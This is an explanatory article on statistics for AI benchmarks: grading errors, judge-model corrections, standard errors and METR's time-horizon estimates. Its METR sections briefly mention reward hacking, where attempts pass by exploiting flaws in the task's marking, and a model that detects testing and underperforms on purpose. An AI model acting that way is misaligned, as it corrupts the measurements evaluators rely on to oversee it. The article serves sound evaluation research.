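| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

The five best models succeeded in 96 to 98% of single attempts but averaged only 86% on family pass^4. GPT-6.2 Astra led Claude Opus 5.5 by 6.6 points on single attempts and by 29.4 points on family pass^4. On family pass@4, the difference was less than a point because nearly every model was at the ceiling. That ceiling can also hide improvement within one model. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned more before answering, its family pass^4 rose from 63.1% to 80.5%, while its family pass@4 stayed at 100%.

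The best models scored lower mainly because they had to get several questions right together, rather than because each question was repeated. Gemini 4 Carbon's score fell from 95.6% to 93.8% when it had to answer a question correctly four times, and to 80.5% when it had to do this for four questions at once.

Repetition mattered so little because Gemini 4 Carbon's failures were concentrated on a few questions that it usually got wrong. If it had a success rate of 95.6% on every question, it would pass all 16 attempts only 49% of the time, which is much lower than its actual score. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from questions that a model failed in all six attempts, and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

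The variants were not interchangeable either. In 61 to 85% of the families where one of the 12 best models made any mistake, its mistakes were all on one of the four variants, whereas a model that simply lacked the skill would have failed all four. Different models also tended to fail the same variant, as 15 of the 18 did in one family about spatial reasoning.

These scores do not measure how reliable the models are in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. They also did not measure human consistency. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but nobody repeated a question or tried the variants.

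Family pass^4 also magnifies rare failures. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer in 1.6% of its attempts, which lowered its score from 67.4% to 63.0%. The score did not fall further because the refusals affected only 4.4% of families. If a grader wrongly failed 1.6% of correct answers at random, about 23% of families with 16 correct answers would contain at least one such mistake.

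## Grading errors and error bars in AI evaluations

The formulas for the mean score, pass@k and pass^k assume that every grade is correct. But a set of tests can miss a bug in a program, and a language model acting as a grader can accept a confident wrong answer. Testers can correct for such errors if they know the error rates.

### Correcting the mean score

Suppose a grader accepts 95% of correct attempts and 10% of wrong ones. If a model's true mean score is 60%, the grader accepts 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 61% of its attempts. In general, if the grader accepts a share *a* of correct attempts and a share *b* of wrong ones, the observed score *s* and the true score θ are related by

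$$s=a\theta+b(1-\theta)=b+(a-b)\theta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta=\frac{s-b}{a-b}$$

An observed score of 61% therefore gives (0.61 − 0.10)/0.85 = 60%.

The two kinds of error nearly cancel in this example, but they would not for a much weaker or stronger model. A model with a true score of 20% would receive 27%, and one with a true score of 90% would receive 86.5%. The grader also makes every difference between models' scores look 15% smaller than it is.

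Because the formula is linear, testers get the same result whether they correct each problem's success rate and then average, or average the rates first and correct once. A single correction is enough only if *a* and *b* are the same for all attempts. If a grader accepts 5% of wrong algebra answers and 30% of wrong geometry answers, testers should correct the two subjects separately.

### How pass@k magnifies grading errors

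Suppose a grader accepts 1% of wrong attempts, at random. If a model never solves a problem, the chance that the grader accepts at least one of 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. On a benchmark made up of such problems, the mean score would be too high by 1 percentage point and pass@100 by 63. False rejections lower pass^k in a similar way.

The straight-line formula cannot correct pass@k. If the grader accepts every correct attempt, there is another formula that can. For a problem with success rate *p*, such a grader rejects all *k* attempts with probability $(1-b)^k(1-p)^k$, so

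$$\text{true pass@}k=1-\frac{1-\text{observed pass@}k}{(1-b)^k}$$

With *b* = 1%, an observed pass@100 of 82% becomes 51% after correction. The division also multiplies any noise in the observed score by 2.7. With *b* = 10%, it would multiply the noise by about 38,000, making the correction useless.

If the grader also rejects some correct attempts, no formula can recover the true score from the final score alone on every benchmark. For example, suppose a grader rejects half of all correct attempts and never accepts a wrong one. On one benchmark, the model solves half the problems on every attempt and never solves the rest. On another, it has a success rate of 0.293 on every problem. The true pass@2 is 50% on both, but the observed pass@2 is 37.5% on the first and 27.1% on the second. As with the noise from a small number of attempts, testers therefore have to correct the success rates of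 individual problems, for example when they fit a beta distribution.

Pass@100 also depends on how the errors are spread over the problems. Suppose a set of tests accepts every wrong program on 1% of problems and none on the others. The false acceptance rate is still 1%, but a model that solves nothing would get a pass@100 of 1% instead of 63%.

### Correcting the scores of judge models

People are slow and expensive graders, so testers often use a language model, called a judge model, instead. To learn its error rates, they have people grade some of the same answers.

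In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) use the straight-line correction, which epidemiologists have applied to imperfect medical tests since 1978. They add a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. They simulated a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. At most levels of true accuracy, 95% intervals calculated from the judge's raw marks almost never contained the true score. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

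They also tested the method on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. The correction reduced the bias for all six models. The intervals contained the true win rate in 95 to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide on average.

The width is partly due to the formula dividing by *a* − *b*, which magnifies every uncertainty when the judge is poor. Suppose the simulated judge grades an unlimited number of answers, half of them correct, and people check 100 correct and 100 wrong answers to estimate its error rates. The corrected score then has a standard error (the typical distance between an estimate and the truth) of 4.6 points. Averaging 200 human marks without using the judge would have given a standard error of 3.5 points.

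Lee and colleagues calculated that the corrected judge is the better choice only if it is right at least 85% of the time. This threshold assumes that the judge is equally accurate on correct and wrong answers and that the true score is near 50%, the most favourable case. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, but one was on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

### Prediction-powered inference

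In prediction-powered inference (PPI), testers take the judge's average mark over all answers and add the average difference between human and judge marks (human minus judge) on a random sample. Suppose the judge accepts 61% of all answers. In a random sample of 100, it accepts 63 and people accept 61. The judge's acceptance rate on the sample is 2 points too high, so the estimate is 61 − 2 = 59%.

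A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge a weight λ:

$$\hat\theta=\text{human average on sample}+\lambda\,(\text{judge average on all}-\text{judge average on sample})$$

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the judge's grades. In the example, λ = 0.5 gives 61 + 0.5 × (61 − 63) = 60%. Testers choose the λ that minimizes the variance, so a useless judge gets a weight near zero and does little harm.

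*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that with large samples even the original PPI is more precise than the error-rate correction, unless the judge is perfect. In the paper's simulations, PPI++ intervals were typically 35 to 55% narrower than PPI intervals. When the judge was right only 60% of the time, the error-rate correction gave intervals about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

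They then compared Claude Opus 4 with three other models on Chatbot Arena data, using human votes for 10% of the 414 to 494 comparisons for each pair of models. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with PPI and 76 to 96 with the error-rate correction. But the 41 to 49 human votes alone would give an interval 23 to 26 points wide by the usual formula, so these judges seem to have added no precision.

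The gain from a judge depends on the correlation ρ between its marks and human marks. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for how many human marks the combined data are worth:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N_{\text{human}}}{1-\rho^2\,(1-N_{\text{human}}/N)}$$

Here *N* is the total number of answers. With 50 human marks and 1,000 answers, a judge with ρ² = 0.4 makes the estimate as precise as 81 human marks alone would. The grader that accepts 95% of correct and 10% of wrong attempts has a ρ² of 0.73 when the true score is 60%, which raises the equivalent to about 163 marks. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and considers judges below 0.2 not worth using. Most of the judges in Chen, Lu and colleagues' study were below 0.2, going by the error rates they report.

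The correction is still needed when a judge agrees closely with people. In Arawjo's simulations of tests on raw judge scores, false positives (finding a difference where none exists) were most common on rating scales when agreement was 0.80 to 0.90, a range that researchers often call "almost perfect". For yes-or-no marks, higher agreement reduced the risk, but a judge with an agreement of 0.81 could still produce false positives 37% of the time instead of the intended 5%. This is probably because even a small bias looks statistically significant when the judge makes little random error.

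PPI kept the rate near 5%, provided that humans graded a random sample of the answers. Arawjo advises at least 30 human marks for each model or condition. Testers should not use those marks to improve the judge's instructions, because the judge would then look more accurate on the sample than it is elsewhere.

### Whether judge errors carry over to other models

Testers could avoid collecting many human marks by measuring a judge's error rates once and reusing them for every new model. Lee and colleagues show that this correction stays unbiased, even if the new model is much better or worse than the old one, as long as the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct. But PPI corrects the final average without modelling the judge, so it needs human marks on each new model's answers, much as output correction needs a power record for each wind farm.

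However, a judge's error rates may also depend on which model wrote the answer. Suppose testers measured the rates of 95% and 10% on one model, but a second model writes more persuasive wrong answers, and the judge accepts 20% of them. If the second model's true score is 60%, its observed score is 65%, and correcting it with the old rates gives 64.7%, which is still 4.7 points too high. The additional wrong answers the judge accepts add 4 points to the observed score, and the correction increases this error to 4.7 points because it divides by *a* − *b*, which is 0.85 here. With a poor judge for which *a* − *b* is 0.3, the same 4 points would become about 13.

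Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this with answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The correct answers were known, so Fiedler could calculate the true difference between the models. The table gives Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen in percentage points, with 95% intervals, when Mistral Large was the judge.

| Method | Mathematics (true lead 0.3) | Biology (true lead 4.8) |
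|---|---|---|
| Raw judge marks | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Same error rates for both models | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Separate error rates for each model | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) |
| PPI++ | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) |

Gemma was better than Qwen in biology, but the raw marks put it well behind, and correcting both models with the same error rates nearly tripled Qwen's apparent lead. The judge distinguished correct from wrong answers much better for Qwen (*a* − *b* = 0.38) than for Gemma (0.09). Another judge, Gemma 4 31B, also wrongly put Gemma behind Qwen.

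PPI++ estimated the lead with the right sign but about three times too large. Fiedler attributes this to the poor judge. An unlucky split of the questions may also have contributed, because PPI++ should be nearly unbiased for any judge when the human marks are a random sample.

Fiedler recommends comparing *a* − *b* between models before sharing error rates. This check would have given a clear warning in biology but not in mathematics, where the difference was within the margin of error even though shared rates falsely put Qwen ahead. The check also requires human marks for every model, which removes much of the saving from sharing rates.

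A judge model's error rate may not carry over from one benchmark to another. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) ranks 21 judge models on three benchmarks, using 541,000 judgments, and some judges move by as many as 14 places between benchmarks. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a correction that can use different error rates for different kinds of output. This could handle a judge that is reliable only on some kinds, as long as the testers know which kinds to separate.

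### Standard errors with repeated attempts

Even with perfect grading, a benchmark score is uncertain because testers use a limited number of problems and attempts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) brought clustered standard errors into AI evaluation. These treat related results, such as ten attempts at one problem, as a group instead of as independent evidence.

Suppose a model scores 70% on a benchmark of 100 problems. Its success rates have a variance of 0.15 between problems, and the marks have an average variance of 0.06 within a problem. If testers want to know how the model would do on similar new problems, the variance of the score from *M* problems with *n* attempts each is

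$$\frac{1}{M}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}{n}\right)$$

With 10 attempts per problem, this is (0.15 + 0.006)/100 = 0.00156, which gives a standard error of 3.9 percentage points. Testers who treat the 1,000 attempts as independent get √(0.21/1000), or 1.4 points, which would be correct for 1,000 different problems with one attempt each.

If testers only want to know how the model does on these 100 problems, the variation between problems adds no uncertainty, because the test already includes every problem they care about. The variance is then 0.06/1000, and the standard error is 0.8 points.

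| Attempts per problem | Standard error for similar new problems | Treating attempts as independent | Standard error for these 100 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Unlimited | 3.9 | 0 | 0 |

Treating the ten attempts at each problem as independent is like trusting an underdispersed ensemble. The attempts share the problem's difficulty, just as ensemble members share their model's errors, so extra attempts do not reduce that part of the uncertainty. A 95% interval calculated from the figure of 1.4 would contain the model's true score on problems of this kind only 53% of the time, but it is nearly twice as wide as it needs to be for the score on these 100 problems. The spread of a wind ensemble can likewise be too narrow for a single weather station and too wide for a grid square.

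*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls the two targets generalized accuracy and benchmark accuracy. It analyses 22 models on three benchmarks. According to NIST's announcement, *New Report*, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Testers therefore need to say which accuracy they mean.

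The standard error of 0.8 points is right only if testers also know the grader's error rates exactly. Suppose they estimated the rates of 95% and 10% by checking 50 correct and 50 wrong attempts. For a true score of 70%, the uncertainty in those rates alone adds a standard error of about 2.9 points to the corrected score. Grading more attempts would not reduce this added error, because the same estimated rates apply to every attempt.

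### The value of more attempts

The intraclass correlation is the share of total variance that lies between problems. In the example it is 0.15/0.21 = 0.71. If it is 1, the model always succeeds or always fails on each problem, so repeating a problem adds no information. If it is 0, all problems have the same success rate, and another attempt at an old problem is as informative as an attempt at a new one.

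*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured this correlation on 99 recent programming problems from LeetCode. Each of 16 models attempted each problem five times with each of two prompts, making 15,840 attempts in total. The main analysis left out two models whose settings were inconsistent. For the other 14, the intraclass correlation ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.74. About 80% of the time, a model either passed a problem in all five attempts or failed it in all five.

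Treating attempts as independent made the intervals about half as wide as they should be for new problems and about twice as wide as they should be for the fixed set. With correct intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking were statistically indistinguishable.

The correlation also means that even unlimited attempts per problem can reduce the variance for new problems by a factor of at most 1 divided by the correlation, compared with a single attempt. The median factor was 1.34, which narrows the interval by 14%. For the model with the lowest correlation, the interval would narrow by 23%. Doubling the number of problems would narrow it by 29%.

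New problems can be expensive, though, since someone has to write and check them. Zhou and colleagues calculate the number of attempts per problem that gives the most precise score for a fixed budget:

$$n^*=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}\times\frac{\text{cost of a new problem}}{\text{cost of an attempt}}}$$

Given the variances in the earlier example, the best number of attempts per problem is about six if a new problem costs 100 times as much as an attempt. One attempt per problem is best when a new problem costs no more than an attempt. But testers need at least two attempts on some problems to measure the variance within problems, and Zhou and colleagues found that two or three were enough.

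These measurements apply to one benchmark at a sampling temperature of 0.3, lower than the 0.6 to 1.0 common in tests of pass@k. Attempts would probably vary more at higher temperatures or on a benchmark with more problems of medium difficulty, and extra attempts would then be more useful. The calculation covers only the mean score, not pass@k.

### Related problems and comparisons between models

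Questions can be related too, for instance when several refer to the same text or, as in *Humanity's First Exam*, are variants of one original. A model that misunderstands a text may get every question about it wrong, so testers should treat those questions as one group. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) found in simulations that grouping related questions made the standard error 1.4 to 2.1 times as large, and reports that Miller found increases of up to three times on real benchmarks.

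The groups are not always labelled. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2026) grouped prompts by similarity of meaning in four sets of security tests. It found that treating every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. If the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of that number, a factor of 5.6 makes it 2.4 times too small.

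Comparing two models on the same problems has the opposite effect, because some of the difficulty is common to both models and cancels out. If each model's score has a standard error of 3.9 points, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 5.6 points when they attempt separate sets of problems. If they attempt the same problems and their per-problem scores have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference falls to 2.5 points.

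Rankings involve many such comparisons, some of which will look significant by chance. Mandujano Reyes compared six models on 1,497 shared questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly when he tested each pair alone, but only three did after he corrected for the number of comparisons.

All these calculations also rely on having enough problems for the errors to follow a normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that the usual formulas estimate uncertainty poorly when a benchmark has fewer than a few hundred problems. If a model solves all 30 problems of a benchmark in one attempt each, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, although a model with a true score of 90% would solve all 30 about 4% of the time.

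## Why capability estimates are harder to recalibrate than weather forecasts

A benchmark score describes how an AI model did on a test, but people usually want to know what the model could do elsewhere. The best-known attempt to express this in one number is the time horizon, from METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines it as the time people typically take on tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. If a model has a horizon of two hours, METR expects it to succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may work much faster.

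METR calculates time horizons in stages, and each stage can add errors, as in a chain that turns wind forecasts into power forecasts. METR can find and correct some of these errors, but it can't check the final result against a direct measurement, as forecasters can with a wind farm's power meter.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's suite contains 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent (a model combined with software that lets it use tools) attempts each task six times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Reviewers then look for attempts that passed by exploiting a flaw in the task or its marking (reward hacking) and change the marks where necessary.

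To measure how long the tasks take people, METR pays professionals to do them as quickly as they can. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the human time is two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR has no valid measured time for 29% of the tasks and uses an expert's estimate instead.

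METR then fits a curve that relates a model's probability of success *p* to the human time *t*:

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

When *t* equals *h*, the probability is 50%, so *h* is the time horizon. The coefficient β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With *h* = 12 hours and β = 0.6, which is close to METR's fit for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, the curve gives these probabilities:

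| Human time | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 12 hours | 30 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted success | 91% | 82% | 50% | 37% |

METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is $h\,(1/4)^{1/\beta}$, or about 1 hour 11 minutes in this example. It then plots successive models' horizons on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. The original estimate for 2019 to 2025 was about seven months.

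### Errors at each stage

The number of successes depends partly on the software around the model. When METR (2026) moved its tests to a new system, the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same tasks rose from 122 to 164 minutes, while GPT-4o's fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes. Much of the difference was probably noise, but GPT-4o did significantly better with the old system. Scoring errors also affect the number of successes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* cites a review that rejected at least 16% of the recorded successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

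The human times are noisier than the marks. METR (2026) estimated that 80% of individual human times lie within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. For most long tasks, METR has only estimates. When it expanded its suite in January 2026, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

This noise also biases the horizons of strong models upwards. The tasks that seem longest include many whose length METR happened to overestimate, so a model that solves them gets too much credit. METR tried to remove the bias with SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation). It added noise to the human times, measured how much the horizon rose, and extrapolated backwards to estimate the horizon without noise. If adding the same amount of noise again multiplies the horizon by 1.57, removing the existing noise should divide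 it by 1.57, which lowers a 12-hour horizon to about 7.6 hours. That is METR's central result for Opus 4.6, but the effect of the added noise in the simulations ranged from no change to a 150% increase in the horizon.

SIMEX is an input correction. It requires an estimate of the noise in the human times but no observation of the model's capability outside the test. It does not correct other faults in the same data. For example, METR discards people's failed attempts, and the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for them raises horizons by 28 to 47%.

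The curve can also have the wrong shape. When METR replaced Opus 4.6's results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with a perfect record, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the substituted results were better. Opus 4.6 had actually failed a few very easy tasks, and the formula can fit those failures only with a gentle slope. A gentle slope raises the predicted success rate on very long tasks, so it raises the 50% horizon while lowering the 80% horizon.

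Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's fixed relationship between how long a task takes people and how difficult it is with a flexible one. They found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI models. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The table shows how much the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 depends on METR's choices.

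| Change to the analysis | Horizon |
|---|---|
| None | 12 h |
| Perfect record on tasks under 15 minutes | 9 h |
| Same slope β for every model | about 8 h 20 min |
| Adjustment for noise in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Unpublished tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Unpublished tasks only, with the noise adjustment | 5 h 20 min |

In METR's own test, using the same slope for every model gave the best predictions for tasks left out of the fit. This version's horizon estimate is about 30% below the published figure.

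### What METR's intervals include

METR calculates its 95% intervals with a bootstrap. It draws task families at random, with repeats allowed, then tasks within each family and attempts at each task. It refits the curve to this sample and repeats this many times. The interval contains the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. For Opus 4.6, it runs from 5.3 to 66 hours.

The bootstrap measures how much a horizon depends on which tasks METR included. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, and every horizon in the table above falls inside the interval for Opus 4.6. But the interval does not account for noise in the human times or for the choice of curve. ErnestScribbler found that adding the uncertainty in human times widens the intervals by 14%. If the people METR timed were all unusually fast or slow, the error could be much larger. A shared error as big as the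 typical difference between two people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

The intervals also apply only to tasks like METR's. For GPT-5, METR's interval runs from 2.0 to 8.0 hours. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which uses different tasks and a language model's estimates of how long they take humans, gives 8.6 to 24.1 hours, which does not overlap with METR's interval. Differences between kinds of work can be even larger. METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software and research.

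### How revisions changed the estimates

In January 2026, METR added 73 tasks to its original 170, removed 15, and changed the definition or human time of another 53. The revision changed the horizons of these six models, in minutes, with the 95% intervals in brackets:

| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
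| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

The older models' horizons fell and the newer models' rose, so the estimated doubling time for progress since 2023 shortened from 165 to 131 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so the revised horizons measure a slightly different quantity.

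In March, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, a penalty that had made every curve too shallow. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

The trend is more robust than the individual horizons. If an error multiplies every horizon by the same factor, the line on the logarithmic plot moves up or down but keeps its slope. ErnestScribbler's changes to the analysis altered the doubling time by less than 10%. The WeirdML horizons double every 4.8 months, close to METR's 4.3 months (131 days), even though the WeirdML horizon is about three times as long as METR's for Opus 4.6 and about four times as long for GPT-5. But an error that grows with task length would change the slope. This could happen if the people METR timed on the harder tasks were more skilled, which ErnestScribbler could not check without more data.

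### Repeated attempts are not a weather ensemble

The members of a weather ensemble are possible outcomes, so forecasters can compare them with the actual weather and find that the ensemble is underdispersed, meaning that its members vary too little. An AI model's attempts at a task are examples of the behaviour that testers want to measure. They directly predict only further attempts at the same task, and because both come from the same process, their spread is automatically right. Testers therefore cannot find a set of attempts underdispersed in this way.

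Widening the spread of a model's attempts, as EMOS widens an ensemble, would not correct anything. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across all models and tasks, Nguyen and Fithian found that every attempt in a set had the same result in 83% of sets, compared with the roughly 60% expected if a task's length alone determined the chance of success. Six failures in six attempts are good evidence that a model fails that task with that software, but they do not indicate how confident testers should be about a different task.

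The bootstrapped horizons are more like an ensemble, because they represent uncertainty about an unknown quantity. METR's revision of its suite was a rough test of them. Most new estimates fell within the old intervals, though the estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell below its interval. But 102 of the original 170 tasks were unchanged, so the old and new estimates should agree more closely than estimates from two separate suites would, and this is only weak evidence that the intervals are wide enough.

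### No verifying observation for capability

Testers can check whether the fitted curve predicts success on tasks left out of the fit. Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group using curves fitted to the other four. Their curves had better average scores than METR's same-slope version on all 12 measures they used, including versions of the Brier score. Much of the gain came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

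People can use such a test to recalibrate predictions about METR's kind of task, but not to check predictions about ordinary work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while most jobs require background knowledge and cooperation with other people. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic check.

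Nguyen and Fithian list the conditions a time horizon must meet to measure capability. For example, the tasks must represent real work, and human time must mean the same thing across tasks. They assume that METR's suite meets these conditions and test only how human time relates to difficulty for AI models. Better predictions on left-out tasks would not reveal that those assumptions were wrong, because the left-out tasks have the same limitations.

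*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. METR has begun to test more open-ended work. Its updated time horizon plot adds much longer tasks and some that require judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of the judgment tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful.

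Even the measured time horizon can be too uncertain to verify a forecast. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted the longest horizon that METR would have measured by the end of the year. Her median forecast was 24 hours, with a 60% chance of a result between about 15 and 40 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) compares this forecast with METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, released soon afterwards. The estimate's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours contains Cotra's whole range, so the measurement was less certain than the forecast. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite, so the suite could not show whether a model had reached 24 hours.

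### Few models to learn from

Even if someone could measure capability in real work, they would have few cases to fit a correction to. Forecasters often fit EMOS to thousands of forecast-observation pairs. Nguyen and Fithian had data on 26 AI models, with only one horizon per model.

Suppose the horizon in real work, *R*, depends on the test horizon, *T*, in the way that EMOS assumes for the centre of a forecast, but on a logarithmic scale:

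$$\log R=a+b\,\log T$$

One model has a test horizon of 2 hours and a known real-work horizon of 20 minutes. A new model has a test horizon of 12 hours. If *b* is 1, the ratio of real-work horizon to test horizon stays the same, and the new model's real-work horizon is 2 hours. If *b* is 0.5, its real-work horizon is 49 minutes. The first model's record fits both values of *b* equally well, so testers would need several models with known real-work horizons to tell which value is right.

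Weather centres can extend their records with reforecasts from their current model. METR has retested old AI models on new tasks, but only 14 of the 33 in its earlier record. Some of the rest were no longer available, and others would have needed major changes to the software around them. Even when an old AI model can be retested, the results show the errors in estimates for that old model, whereas a reforecast shows the errors of the weather model now in use.

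The relationship between test results and performance on real work may also change as developers adopt new training methods. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works best when a program can check the answer, and benchmarks mostly contain such tasks. If it improves benchmark results faster than it improves real work, a correction fitted to older models would leave estimates for newer ones too high.

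### When the test affects the result

AI developers can train a model, even by accident, on the tasks later used to test it or on similar ones, whereas a weather forecast does not affect the weather. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. Excluding them usually changed a model's 50% horizon by no more than 5 to 10%, but it lowered Opus 4.6's by 40%.

Most of that difference came from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks. On the four RE-Bench tasks that Opus 4.5 did not always pass, the average success rate rose from 25% for Opus 4.5 to about 97% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorized information about RE-Bench. METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is just good at this type of task. Removing the public tasks would make the estimate worse if METR is right, but better if the model had trained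 on them.

A model may also detect that it is being tested, and then do worse on purpose or follow instructions more carefully than in ordinary use. Repeating the test would not reveal this, since the model could behave the same way each time. An output correction could account for it only if results from ordinary use were available and the next model reacted to tests in the same way.

### Partial outcomes

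People can observe general capability only through some of its consequences. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often judges consider the result at least as good as a professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

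The index could serve as the verifying observation for someone who wants to know how much freelance work of this kind AI can do. Testers could compare its results with those of cheaper tests across many models and fit an output correction for the cheaper tests. But the index is itself a test, with a fixed set of projects and human judges whose standards may vary. It leaves out conversations with clients, and its results depend on the agent's tools.

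The index also counts a project only if the whole result is good enough. Suppose each project has ten parts, all of which must be right, and an agent's errors on them are independent. An index score of 2.5% would then mean the agent gets each part right 69% of the time, and a score of 41.3% would mean 92%. A sixteenfold rise in completed projects could therefore come from a much smaller rise in reliability on each part. A correction based on the index would suit predictions about whole projects better than predictions about single parts.

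Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied outcomes outside any test by combining records from more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for sharing code, with data on their use of AI tools. The tools raised the number of commits (saved changes to code) by 40% with autocomplete, by a cumulative 140% with interactive coding agents, and by 180% with autonomous ones. Projects rose by only 50% and releases by 30%, as MIT Sloan reports. In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use.

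Correcting a capability estimate to match the 30% rise in releases would be a mistake. Releases also depend on people who decide what to build, review the code and test the product. Demirer and colleagues estimate that AI and human effort are poor substitutes for each other, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. A simple production formula with that elasticity gives coding *C* and other human work *H* equal weight:

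$$\text{output}=\left(\tfrac12\,C^{-3}+\tfrac12\,H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

If coding and human work both start at 1 and coding rises by 180%, output rises by 24%. Even unlimited coding would raise it by only 26%, because the human work stays the same. A small rise in releases is therefore compatible with a very large rise in coding ability. But for someone forecasting the number of software releases, the 30% figure is a direct observation and a suitable basis for output correction.

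AI companies' data on their own research are closer to what is needed to correct time horizons, because they relate success to how long tasks take people. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how coding agents speed up the company's AI research and where their performance remains uneven. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks of another type.

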